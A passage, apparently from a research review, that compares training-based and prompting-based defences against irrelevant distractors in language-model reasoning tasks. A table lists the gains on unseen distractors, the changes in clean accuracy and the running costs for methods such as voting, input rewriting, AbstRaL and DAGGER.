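Training beat prompting on every model, though by less than two points on the largest. The gap was much wider in Huang and colleagues' experiment with DPO. But both experiments used the same kinds of distractors for training and testing, which favours training.

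The next table covers unseen distractors. Its rows come from different models, tests and years, so it can't be used to rank the defences. Gains are in percentage points (F1 points for reading). Depending on the row, the baseline is a copy of the model trained without distractors, a copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (AbstRaL and Seirênes), or the same model without the defence. Empty cells mean the experiment reported no suitable measurement.

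| Defence | Model or test | Gain on unseen distractors | Change in clean accuracy | Running cost per problem | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, distractor always last | Reading, new position and false answers | +4.9 | −0.7 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Training, distractor in the middle | Reading, distractor at the start | +32.8 | | Unchanged | Yes |
| SFT and DPO on inserted tasks | Qwen-3-8B, five tests | | −1.3 | 0.7 to 2.2 times the tokens | Yes |
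| Evolving distractors (Seirênes) | Qwen3-4B | | +4.3 | | Yes |
| Voting | GSM-IC | +15.7 | +1.0 | 20 answers | No |
| Rewriting the input | GSM-IC | +10 to +12 | | A rewrite and an answer | No |
| Longer reasoning | Claude Opus 4, counting | −10 to −15 | | More reasoning tokens | No |
| AbstRaL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM-Plus | +21.3 | +8.7 | | Yes |
| AbstRaL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM-Plus | +0.8 | −4.2 | | Yes |
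| DAGGER, trained | Gemma 3 12B, Bengali maths | +9.7 to +18.1 | +1.6 to +6.5 | 0.6 times the tokens | Yes |
| DAGGER, prompt only | GPT-4.1, Bengali maths | +2.0 to +4.3 | | | No |
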